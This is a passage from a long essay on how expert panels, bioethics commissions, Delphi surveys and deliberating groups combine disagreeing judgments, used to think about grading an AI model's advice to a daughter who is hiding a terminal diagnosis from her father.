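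Some evidence suggests that members do change their minds. Capron remembers that when the President's Commission took up life-sustaining treatment, some commissioners thought it was always wrong for doctors to withdraw it. The commissioners started from a principle they all accepted, that patients should be able to refuse treatment that would not give them an outcome they valued, and reasoned from there until the skeptics changed their views. This is one participant's recollection, but unlike a shift in a median, it includes a reason that could have persuaded someone.

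H. Tristram Engelhardt objected that such agreement reflects who chose the members more than it reflects ethics. If officials appoint people with similar enough outlooks, the group will agree, but a group with different members would have agreed on something else. Leon Kass, the first chair of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, made a similar point when he said that one way to run a commission was to stack it with your own people and force a consensus. He promised not to do this, and his council did not aim for agreement. Pressure can also continue after members are appointed. One hospital's administration sent back an ethics committee's report on a patient and told the committee to pay more attention to costs.

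Engelhardt's deeper argument is that people with different moral foundations have no neutral standpoint from which to settle their disputes. First Things' *The Foundations of Christian Bioethics* summarizes his view that neither revelation nor reason can supply a public morality everyone shares, so public morality can get its authority only from people's actual consent. On this view, eleven commissioners can bind themselves, but their agreement gives nobody else a reason to accept the result.

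Replying to a set of papers on the subject, including one by Engelhardt, Moreno (2002) wrote that his book had tried to understand the role of consensus more than to prescribe it. This defends the book but doesn't answer the objection about authority. Benjamin answers it more directly by limiting when consensus carries moral weight. The group must have a broad membership, identify every reasonable position and give it a fair hearing, and let nobody dominate. If it then agrees without pressure, those who reject its policy must show what is wrong with it. But somebody still has to decide which positions are reasonable, and Engelhardt could say that the appointing official's outlook influences that decision.

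Turnover on the President's Commission partly tests his objection. President Carter appointed the original eleven members, and President Reagan later filled eight vacancies. Capron notes that new members test whether a draft can persuade people who did not help write it. The commission kept issuing reports afterward, so its agreement did not depend entirely on one president's choices. But the two presidents may have chosen the same kinds of respectable professionals, and neither was likely to appoint someone who rejected the whole enterprise.

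Walker and Lovat (2022) argue in *The Moral Authority of Consensus* that the right kind of dialogue gives a decision moral authority. The people affected must take part as equals, without pressure, and examine the reasons behind one another's values, so in their view votes and bargains do not qualify. They are responding to the objection that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a moral conclusion to have force.

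That standard is hard to meet for the daughter's question, because her father is the person most affected and she can't include him in a full discussion without revealing what he has asked not to hear. A panel of strangers would meet it even less well. Walker and Lovat also don't claim that a decision has absolute authority outside the situation in which people reached it, so their argument gives an evaluator little support for applying one panel's verdict to thousands of other families.

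## What panels do when experts go on disagreeing

Some panels remain divided after discussing a case for as long as they can. The evaluator's next step depends on why the panelists disagree. If the hospice nurse gives silence a 3 and the ethicist gives it a 7, they may hold different moral views, they may be imagining the father differently, or one of them may have circled the wrong number.

### Where disagreements come from

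The moderator that Fitch and colleagues describe separates real disagreements from slips and misunderstandings. A moral panel needs a finer sorting, because discussion can shift some real disagreements much more easily than others. Here is how it might look in the daughter's case:

| Source | Example | What the moderator can ask | Can discussion remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A panelist reads the scale backwards and gives a 2 instead of an 8 | "What are your thoughts here?" | Yes |
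| Different readings of the question | One panelist scores the daughter's silence, another scores whether an AI system should advise it | "What did you take a high score to mean?" | Usually |
| Different facts assumed | The nurse pictures a father with no will, the ethicist one whose affairs are in order | "Are you picturing different patients?" | Usually, if someone knows the fact or the panel splits the case |
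| Different weights on shared values | Both care about his calm and his chance to say goodbye, but the nurse cares more about the goodbye | "What would have to change for you to score it differently?" | Sometimes |
| Different moral frameworks | One panelist thinks a daughter owes her father the truth, another that families should carry bad news for their elders | "Would any change in the facts move you?" | Rarely |

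Assumed facts can be hard to spot because panelists rely on their experience of the places they know. Fitch and colleagues describe a doctor who would avoid surgery for a patient because the surgeons at his own hospital are poor. They advise the moderator to remind panelists to base their ratings on an average patient of an average doctor in an average hospital. A nurse whose hospice has excellent counselors might likewise think that telling the father is safer than it would be for most families.

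The moderator can estimate how much of a gap between experts' scores comes from different factual assumptions by telling them what to assume and asking them to score again. Suppose the nurse gave silence a 3 and the ethicist gave it a 7. The moderator tells them to assume that the father has signed a will and said his goodbyes. The nurse moves to 6 and the ethicist stays at 7, so three of the four points came from what they had assumed about the father.

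This won't always work, because moral views can also affect which facts people believe. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, describe disputes, such as those over abortion, that persist even when everyone means well and has plenty of time. These disputes often include factual disagreements, but those may result from the moral one. A panelist who thinks silence is wrong may also be quick to predict that the father will find out. If the moderator stipulates that he won't and her score doesn't change, the prediction was probably not her real reason.

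### Rewording the question or splitting the case

The easiest response is to clarify the question and have everyone rate it again. This works when the disagreement comes from slips or misreadings, but the new wording can leave out the hard part of the question, as it did when the overtreatment panel stopped asking about "limited" evidence.

If panelists have assumed different facts, they can split the case instead. This makes the list longer, since six yes-or-no details about the father would produce 64 scenarios. Fitch and colleagues warn moderators not to split too quickly, because panelists sometimes ask for a new distinction and then find, after more discussion, that it wouldn't change their scores.

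A split can also show what was missing from the AI's answer. The daughter never said whether her father had made a will. If the panel rates silence 7 when he has a will and 3 when he doesn't, the AI should ask about the will or make its advice depend on it. The AI partly did this by telling her to ask what he would want to settle if time were short.

### Which disputes discussion settles

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied disagreement among 316 online workers. Some decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a more objective task with a written definition. The workers first labeled the texts alone. The researchers then put people who disagreed into small groups to argue by text chat under pseudonyms. Afterwards, each person privately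 chose a label again or called the case "irresolvable".

The analysis covered 308 groups and counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same label. Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if members blamed it on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the study's statistical model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when every member called the case subjective as when nobody did. The odds were about a quarter as high for fuzzy definitions and for contradictory evidence.

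These figures may exaggerate how well the source of a dispute predicts its outcome. The model used the reasons workers gave after the discussion, when a group that had failed to agree might conclude that the case was a matter of taste. Workers were also poor at predicting disagreement in advance. Their accuracy was 61 percent on the objective task, where guessing would give 50, and no better than chance on sarcasm. A moral panel probably has to discuss its disputes to find out which ones will last.

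Groups were also more likely to resolve their disputes when one person did most of the writing than when members contributed equally. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from people who stopped arguing.

Experts can settle far more. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three sleep technologists to assign 1,920 half-minute segments of sleep recordings to one of five stages. The technologists disagreed on 29 percent of the segments. The researchers picked 30 of the disputed segments for them to discuss in person, with no time limit and no requirement to agree. The technologists reached a unanimous decision on all 30, though they had the option of calling a segment irresolvable.

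The discussions did more than confirm the majority's view, since the kappa between the majority's original labels and the final decisions was only 0.54. One technologist's original labels had a kappa of 0.02 with the final decisions, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. That person gave up many first judgments, but we can't tell from kappa whether the others argued well or just persistently.

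Some causes were easy to fix. For example, the technologists had set their screens to different scales, so the same signal looked different to each of them. Three of the 30 disputes disappeared once the group had settled a nearby segment. Similarly, in the daughter's case, a panel that first agrees on whether the father's refusal is genuine may have less to argue about afterwards. But the technologists agreed on the five stages, whereas moral panelists may disagree about which considerations count at all.

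*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) followed with a larger study of 36 experts and 4,543 disputed sleep segments. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines all helped to explain both why experts disagreed at first and whether discussion resolved their disagreement. Chen and Zhang (2023) built a procedure that collects more context for ambiguous cases and sends cases on which people disagree to a discussion that produces new guidelines.

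Better case descriptions may reduce disagreement about AI answers only a little. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' disagreements in a benchmark of AI answers to health questions. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But these fixable problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

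### Declining to decide

A panel that is still divided can call the case uncertain, as RAND/UCLA panels do. This avoids claiming a consensus that doesn't exist, but the label doesn't distinguish a split panel from one whose members gave middling ratings. Fitch and colleagues suggest that uncertain ratings can show where a clinical trial would be most useful. In the daughter's case, a study could measure how often patients who refuse a diagnosis later wish they had known, but it couldn't settle how much a calm summer is worth.

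A panel can also make no recommendation, which respects both sides but isn't neutral. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that when a government sets no policy on a disputed practice, the practice is allowed or forbidden by default. Likewise, if a panel gives the daughter no advice and she does nothing, her father still won't know.

For an evaluator, making no recommendation usually means leaving a question out of the test. If the panel splits on 30 of 100 questions and the evaluator drops them, an AI system could give terrible answers to all 30 and still get a perfect score. The evaluator would do better to keep the questions and grade the answers on whatever the panel agrees on, such as not lying to the father if he asks.

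### The Warnock Committee's vote and its dissents

When a panel has to produce one rule, it can vote. The British government set up Mary Warnock's committee in 1982 to recommend policy on fertility treatment and embryo research. *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985) describes how the members first had to work out what they disagreed about. Many asked when life begins, whether an embryo has rights, or whether it is a person. Warnock thought these only looked like questions of fact. An embryo is alive, but so are an egg and a sperm, and calling something a person is a decision about how to treat it. The committee eventually asked how people ought to treat an embryo, which made the question clearer but did not settle it.

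Most members thought that the benefits of research justified using embryos at the earliest stage, when their connection to any future baby was remote. They could not base a time limit on pain alone, because a scientist could then keep embryos alive for weeks under anesthetic, which Warnock thought nobody would accept. They chose 14 days from fertilization, a judgment she admitted was intuitive and perhaps sentimental.

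The minority argued that an embryo is potentially a person, so the law must protect it as it protects actual people. Warnock replied that an egg is also a potential person if the right things happen to it. Her opponents answered that researchers create these embryos deliberately and then destroy them. She said the researchers had a good motive, to improve human life. She wrote that at that point neither side had anything left to say that could reconcile them.

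Warnock did not see the 14-day limit as a compromise, though it looks like one. Nobody on the committee wanted unregulated research, so the choice was between limited research and none, and she saw no halfway position. The committee recommended what most members thought right and printed three expressions of dissent in its 1984 report. The members who opposed embryo research still supported a body to regulate it. A minority wanted to allow surrogacy under controls, but everyone wanted to ban commercial agencies.

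Warnock suspected that ministers had hoped for a unanimous answer. She thought the committee was right not to give them one, because a committee without divisions would have been unrepresentative. She also rejected a proposal by Peter Singer and Deane Wells to fill such committees with experts in ethics. She saw no reason why members should agree in the end, even if they all knew the theories equally well.

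The report became the basis of British law on embryo research despite the dissents (Hammond Browning, 2015, *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence*). A minority report records the losing side's reasons for anyone who later reopens the question, but the majority's rule still binds everyone.

Warnock's committee needed a single rule because, as she put it, the law can't contradict itself. Someone grading AI answers usually doesn't need a single rule, because more than one answer can pass.

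### Ten votes, seven votes and many reasons

The US President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but divided over creating cloned embryos for research, which would destroy the embryos. Its 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, includes both sides' views on research cloning in its main text.

Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium on the research, and seven recommended allowing it under strict regulation. The law professor Stephen Carter, the eighteenth member, is not listed with either group, and PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002) reported that one member took no position.

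Each side wrote its own moral case. Supporters of the research argued from the duty to relieve suffering, but they disagreed about the embryo. Most of them thought it deserved special respect and accepted a 14-day limit. A few thought it had no special moral status and that the research raised no unusual moral problem. Opponents argued that it was wrong to create human life in order to use and destroy it, and that approving this would make society less willing to respect moral limits. They said they also cared about patients, but did not think easing suffering was people's only obligation.

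The ten members who voted for a moratorium also held different views. Some thought the research could never be ethical, while others wanted time to design regulations that might later allow it. A reader who saw only the vote could easily assume that all ten opposed the research.

The President's Council on Bioethics printed personal statements in an appendix that make these differences clearer. Robert George and Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, who voted for the moratorium, argued that an embryo is a human being at an early stage and deserves full moral respect. Rebecca Dresser voted with them but could imagine studies valuable enough to justify creating embryos. She first wanted to know whether scientists could answer the same questions in other ways. If one more member of the majority had shared her view, nine of the 17 who took a position would have accepted the research in some circumstances.

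Dresser's doubts were partly about facts. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist who opposed a moratorium, argued that waiting would not help because only the research itself could supply the missing information. New evidence might have led Dresser and Blackburn to agree, but it would not have changed George's mind about what an embryo is.

The members unanimously accepted the whole report as a fair account of their views and of the debate, but this did not mean they agreed with its arguments. Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist, wrote in his statement, "I disagree with most of the moral reasoning argued in this report."

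For the daughter's question, an evaluator could use a report like this in the same way as the results of a policy Delphi. But producing one takes a lot of work. The council spent six months on cloning, and an evaluator may have hundreds of answers to grade.

### Publishing every score

Publishing the whole distribution of scores takes much less work. Readers can see how large the minority is and apply their own rule for combining the scores. But this doesn't produce a single grade, and readers can't tell from the scores why anyone disagreed. Three scores of 2 might come from people who assumed that the father had no will, or from people who would never hide a diagnosis.

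A short reason beside each score would help readers. Some evidence suggests that readers learn from experts' arguments as well as their verdicts. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye care professionals received feedback on their mistakes. They understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better when they could also read how experts had argued about the case. Those cases had a correct diagnosis, though, and a reader of moral arguments may prefer the side they already agreed with.

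### Should a panelist move toward the others?

Suppose the nurse still thinks silence deserves a 3 after hearing everyone's arguments. The other eight panelists, who are as well informed and careful as she is, give it a 6 or a 7. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement.

Conciliationists think the nurse should move toward the other panelists, or at least become less sure of her view. Their standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out what each person owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason beyond the disagreement itself to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident in their answers. In the same way, the nurse can't dismiss the other panelists as poor judges just because they disagree with her, since that would assume she is right about the question in dispute.

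Defenders of the steadfast view reply that a dissenting panelist should consider the reasons for each position, not only how many people hold it. If she has weighed the case correctly and the others haven't, moving toward them would give bad reasoning the same weight as good reasoning. They add that conciliationism undermines itself, since equally able philosophers disagree about it. It might also leave people with few firm moral convictions, because most have intelligent opponents. But standing firm is risky, because a mistaken panelist feels just as sure of her reasoning as a correct one.

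The restaurant bill is also a poor model for many moral disputes. The friends can check how often each of them has been right before, but nobody has a record of how often the nurse or the ethicist has been right about moral questions. Each has to rely partly on their own moral views to decide whether the other is as good a judge. If they disagree about a dozen related questions, each may reasonably doubt that the other is. But a fanatic could use the same reasoning to dismiss everyone who disagrees with him.

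How far she should move therefore depends on the source of the disagreement. If she may have misread the case or missed a fact, the bill is a good comparison, and eight dissenters give her a strong reason to check her work. The reason is weaker if everyone agrees on the facts and she cares more than the others about the chance to say goodbye. Even then, she should take the disagreement seriously if some of the eight have lost a parent after choosing the other way. The eight should also count for less if they trained together than if they reached their views separately.

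Even if she becomes less confident, she has a good reason to keep her score, because the evaluator already combines all nine. If she moves from 3 to 6 out of deference, the majority's view counts twice, and the panel appears to agree although nobody has offered a new reason. She should change her score only if something she heard changed how she sees the case. The evaluator could ask her separately how confident she is, so that she can express her doubts without hiding her disagreement.

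## What averaging independent ratings does, and tests where the answer can be checked

The simplest way to combine a panel's scores is to average them. How much this improves on one person's judgment depends on the kinds of mistakes the panelists make. To work that out, suppose for now that the AI's advice to the daughter has a true score, such as the one people would give it after full reflection.

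### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the best-known case, Francis Galton studied guesses of an ox's weight at a farmers' fair. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts that the median of hundreds of independent guesses was more accurate than any single guess.

Averages can do this because some people guess too high and others too low. The usual explanation makes two assumptions, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. People's errors must not tend to go in the same direction together, and people must be right on average. A panel will rarely satisfy both, and a formula gives the cost:

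expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Here n is the number of raters, b is a bias they all share, s is the standard deviation of their individual errors around that bias, and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors.

The bias appears in full because if nine scores are all half a point too generous, their mean is too. The other term is the variance of the mean of n correlated errors. Each of the n raters contributes s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of raters contributes r × s². Dividing the total by n² gives s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

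Suppose b is 0.5 and s is 2, on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows the expected squared error for three values of r:

| Number of raters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.38 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 1.76 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 1.48 | 2.67 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 1.45 | 2.65 |

With r at 0.3, going from one rater to nine cuts the error from 4.25 to 1.76. Another 91 raters only reduce it to 1.48, and no number of raters can bring it below 1.45. An error of 1.45 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.2 points (its square root), and most of it comes from mistakes the raters share about this particular answer. They might all have liked its gentle tone, or all assumed the father had made a will.

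People with the same training probably share more of their mistakes. If shared training raises r to 0.6, three raters from different backgrounds do better than any number of similar ones. A former patient can therefore improve a panel of doctors even if she is no better a judge than they are, as long as her mistakes differ from theirs.

Similar raters also look more reliable than they are. The spread of scores within a panel reflects only the errors that its members don't share, so the expected variance is s²(1 − r). That is 2.8 when r is 0.3 but only 1.6 when r is 0.6, so the panel trained alike agrees more closely even though it is further from the truth. An evaluator who calculated a standard error from nine of its scores in the usual way would report about 0.4 points, although the panel's typical error is about 1.7.

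Nobody can calculate b or r from the scores alone, since both describe distances from a true value.

### What the mean and the median hide

The mean is a poor summary when a few people are wildly wrong. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland. For population density, the correct answer was 184 people per square kilometer. The median estimate was 130, but the mean was 2,644 because some students guessed the wrong order of magnitude. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21 percent of cases.

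A rating scale limits how far one mistaken rating can move the result. A panelist who reads the scale backwards and gives a 1 instead of a 9 lowers the mean of nine scores by about 0.9 points, and might not move the median at all. Using the median also gives panelists less reason to exaggerate, because changing an 8 to a 9 has no effect on a median of 7.

But the median can be very unstable when a panel splits into two camps. Suppose four panelists give silence a 2 and five give it a 7. The median is 7 and the mean is 4.8. If one panelist changes a 7 to a 2, the median drops to 2, while the mean only drops to 4.2.

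The mean is steadier, but it falls in the middle of the scale, where no rater placed the advice. Adding raters would make the 4.8 more precise without bringing it closer to any rater's opinion. The RAND/UCLA rule would at least flag both versions of this panel as divided.

When raters split into two camps, there may also be no single true score. If the split would remain after full reflection, the error formula has no single value to measure error against, and an evaluator should report each camp's score and size.

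### Scores that contradict one another

Averaging can also produce a set of scores that no sensible person would hold together. The three raters from the start, Ann, Ben and Carla, showed this with votes. It happens with scores too:

| | The father's refusal is genuine | A genuine refusal binds his family | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 8 | 2 |
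| Mean | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Each rater is consistent. The conclusion, silence, depends on both premises, so each person rates it as low as the premise they doubt more. Yet the panel's median ratings show strong agreement with both premises and strong disagreement with the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this inconsistency the discursive dilemma.

Using means would avoid the contradiction if each person's score for silence were the average of their scores for the two premises. Ann would then give silence an 8 and the others would give it a 5, for a mean of 6, which matches the means for the premises. But people often treat a moral reason as a condition that has to hold, in which case a high score on one premise can't make up for a low score on another.

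Adding raters won't help if the new ones divide in the same way, but a discussion might. If Ben convinced Carla that the refusal was genuine, she would favor silence, and the majority view on the conclusion would be consistent with the majority views on the premises.

An evaluator therefore has to decide, before seeing the scores, whether to count the panel's verdict or its view of the reasons. The problem is easy to miss with a rubric, which gives an AI answer points for each consideration it handles well. In this example, an answer could earn full marks for accepting both premises and still recommend silence, which two of the three raters think is wrong.

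### When people see one another's estimates

Rating independently keeps panelists from picking up each other's mistakes, but also from learning what the others know. Experiments using questions whose answers can be checked can test which effect matters more.

Dalkey's students at RAND became only slightly more accurate after seeing the group's answers. Later experiments favored Delphi somewhat more. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of individual judgments, two in which they did worse and two ties. Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

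A tally like this gives small and large improvements the same weight. The results also depend on the questions. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a multiple-choice experiment in which people revised their answers after seeing only an anonymous summary. They influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions, and the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was.

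Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers can harm a group's estimates. Students sat in isolated cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times, earning money for good estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates much more alike without significantly reducing the group's error. The students also became more confident.

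An identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite shows how people can improve individually while their average stays just as wrong:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

Suppose the true score is 5 and three panelists give 4, 6 and 8. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. That average is the sum of the variance of their scores, 2.67, and the squared error of their mean, 1. If the panelists see the mean and all move to 6, their average squared error falls from 3.67 to 1, but the squared error of the mean is still 1. The evaluator's estimate is no more accurate, and the final scores no longer show that anyone gave a 4.

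The Zurich experiment may have been an unusually unfavorable test of social influence. Students who saw the group's average got little help from a mean of, for example, 2,644 when the true answer was 184. Their guesses improved slightly, partly because the typical guess was too low and the inflated mean pulled it up.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put people into online networks of 40 and asked them questions such as how many candies a jar contained. Each person saw the average answer of four neighbors and could revise twice. The error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of 13 networks. The spread of answers fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.55, so anyone who used convergence to measure the gain in accuracy would have greatly overestimated it.

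The mean improved because people with better answers changed them less, while everyone else moved toward them. The better-informed students in Dalkey's experiments also seem to have changed their answers less. This works only if no one person has too much influence. Becker (2018) explains in a dissertation that when one highly connected person influences everyone else, the group's accuracy depends on whether that person is right.

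Ordinary conversation may give one person outsized influence even when everyone can speak. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20. Half the groups chatted online for three minutes, and the other half exchanged only numbers, as in a Delphi survey without comments. The average estimate improved in 54 percent of the groups that talked and 45 percent of those that exchanged numbers, and neither figure is clearly different from 50 percent.

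The effect of discussion depended on members' initial estimates, which the averages don't show. Discussion improved the estimate in 69 percent of trials when most members had started on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, but in only 40 percent when most had started on the other side. It was also more likely to help when the most talkative member had started on the truth's side. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, so it was largely luck whether the most talkative member pulled the group toward the truth.

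For example, suppose five panelists give silence 3, 4, 7, 7 and 7, for a mean of 5.6. Three of the five would pull the group in the right direction if the true score is 7, but only two would if it is 4. The scores before the meeting are the same either way, so the evaluator can't use them to predict whether talking will help.

### Small groups that reason together

The most encouraging result for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People first wrote down their own answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, they privately answered all eight again. This is close to a rate-discuss-rerate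 panel, except that the groups had to agree on an answer.

The main comparisons used the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial estimates. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the revised answers reduced the error by less than 3 percent, so having a second try doesn't explain the improvement.

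The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their decisions. People can't always explain accurately how they reached a decision, but the students' account fits the finding that none of the seven rules matched the groups' accuracy.

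One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial estimates, and two groups did no better than ten individuals. Groups did better only when the researchers averaged three or more of them. The private answers people gave after the discussion were generally more accurate than the groups' joint answers when the researchers averaged the same number of people. For an evaluator, these results favor private rerating over a consensus verdict, and several small panels over one large meeting.

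The error formula helps explain why using several groups worked so well. Discussion reduced the groups' bias, but it also made answers within each group more alike, which raised the correlation between their errors. Answers from different groups moved further apart. Taking each person from a different group kept the lower bias and avoided much of the correlation, so it cut the error by a further 26 percent on average. The average of revised answers from only five people in five different groups was more accurate than the average of every initial answer in the auditorium.

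People can make progress on estimating the Eiffel Tower's height in a minute because one of them may remember how tall another building is. Parts of the daughter's question are similar, since a nurse may know how quickly patients at this stage lose the strength to sign papers. Other parts are different, and Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where it is easy to tell whether a group is right.

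Panelists may also get most of the benefit without talking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. After people read a short debate between two copies of an AI model, one arguing for each statement, their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. When a single AI model argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

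Combining people's votes did better still. The groups' votes were right 43 percent of the time before their members read the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards, though the members never talked to each other. In another condition, people read the debate and then discussed the question in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

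These findings don't necessarily conflict with the ones from Buenos Aires. The TEDx audience had heard no arguments before they talked, while Carro and colleagues' participants had just read the case for each side. If meetings help mainly by exposing people to arguments, a panel that has already read good ones has less to gain from meeting. Ten minutes of discussion among strangers is also a weak test of what a day-long meeting of professionals could add.

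### Medical panels by post and in person

Medical panels deal with questions more like the daughter's, which mix facts and judgment. Only one of the comparisons here checked the results against something outside the panel. *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) divided 213 English general practitioners and mental health professionals into four Delphi groups and four nominal groups. All of them first rated by post the same four treatments as in the English experiment on membership and briefing. The nominal groups then met and rated the treatments again privately, while the Delphi groups only received feedback.

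The two methods agreed with the research evidence about equally often. The odds ratio was 1.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.61, so there could be a real difference in either direction. If the baseline method matched the evidence in half the scenarios, the other could plausibly have matched it in 44 to 62 percent.

Members of the nominal groups agreed more closely with one another in the final round, but they had also done so in the first round, before they met. Either the two sets of groups differed from the start, or people rated more cautiously because they expected to discuss their scores. An evaluator who compared only the final scores would have wrongly attributed this existing agreement to the meeting.

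The Delphi groups were much more reliable, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89 against 0.41 and 0.65 for the groups that met. This may be because each meeting develops differently, as happened when the TEDx groups moved apart, while a Delphi group that sees only a summary has fewer ways to diverge. With just four groups of each kind, one unusual meeting could account for much of the gap. The Delphi groups' ratings were also no closer to the evidence, despite being more reliable.

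The study recommends a hybrid that would combine Delphi's reliability with the better understanding of disagreements that people get from meeting. The Buenos Aires results suggest that holding several meetings and averaging their answers could also improve reliability.

Postal and in-person panels also tend to reach similar conclusions under the RAND/UCLA method. RAND's comparisons of the two formats produced kappas of 0.57, 0.70 and 0.76. *Comparison of Appropriateness Ratings for Cataract Surgery* (Tobacman, Scott and colleagues, 2001) compared two mixed panels, one that met and one that worked only by mail, and found a weighted kappa of 0.64. The panels put about 68 percent of the scenarios in the same category, and one panel called surgery appropriate while the other called it inappropriate in only 1 percent.

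The panel that met rated fewer scenarios as uncertain and more as appropriate. Tobacman and colleagues think that face-to-face discussion resolved some of the uncertainty. Discussion may have given panelists good reasons to decide, or it may have made them less willing to choose "uncertain", and the ratings would look the same either way. The panels also had different members, which may explain some of the difference.

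There are few other comparisons of medical panels, and they are hard to combine because researchers have tested different methods and run the same method in different ways. *Human Computation as a New Method for Evidence-Based Knowledge Transfer* lists two studies that found no difference in final ratings between methods and one that found limited differences. Earlier work had found the opposite of the English result about which groups agree more closely. The trial's results suggest that the choice of method matters less when the evidence supports what clinicians already believe or do. If so, an evaluator should worry most about procedure when a panel prefers silence out of professional habit.

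Parallel panels may agree less when asked what a term should mean. In *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) asked four online panels, with 119 members in all, which features define "continuous quality improvement", an approach to improving health care. After working separately over three weeks, the panels agreed on five of the 11 features, with a four-way kappa of 0.36. No trial can show which features belong in a definition, so nobody could tell which panel had come closest to the right answer.

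## What discussion does to moral judgments

Researchers can test how discussion affects moral judgments even when a question has no answer key. They ask people for their private judgments, let them talk until they agree on a verdict, and then ask each of them in private again. If the group's verdict differs from what the members thought beforehand, the discussion had an effect, though probably a smaller one than it seemed if members drop the verdict once they are alone.

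### Juries that went further than their jurors

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, assigned more than 3,000 jury-eligible people to over 500 mock juries to consider punitive damages, the money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment. Jurors first judged the case alone, so the researchers could compare each jury's decision with the median of its members' private judgments.

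When the juries set an amount in dollars, their awards were systematically higher than that median. The researchers' explanation is that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. For example, a juror who wants $2 million can say that a rich company won't notice anything less, while one who wants $500,000 has to defend going easy on a company that everyone agrees behaved badly.

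When the juries rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Psychologists call this group polarization, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to each other.

Suppose five panelists privately rate the AI's advice 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, then discuss it and agree on an 8. Someone may have made a good argument that persuaded the others. But the same process might have moved a panel that started around 3 down to 2, so the evaluator can't assume that the higher score reflects the quality of the advice.

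Deliberation also made the dollar awards less predictable, though individual jurors' amounts were already erratic. Part of the trouble is probably that dollars have no upper limit and no fixed meaning as a measure of blame. A scale from 1 to 9 limits how far a panel can go, but it doesn't prevent polarization, since the juries polarized on a rating scale too.

### Trios and their middle member

The Buenos Aires team that had tested group estimates of the Eiffel Tower's height also put moral questions to a TEDx audience. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) analyzes answers from 3,288 people in groups of three. Participants heard four scenarios and rated how acceptable someone's behavior was in each, from 0 to 10. In one, a family hiding from soldiers smothers a crying baby so that the rest can survive. In another, researchers delete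 an AI program that says it is afraid and asks them not to.

People also rated how confident they were. Each trio then had two minutes per scenario to agree on a number, or to write an X if they couldn't. The organizers told them that agreeing brought no advantage. Finally, everyone rated the scenarios privately again. A second experiment, with 582 people at a TED conference in Vancouver, used two scenarios and left out the final private ratings.

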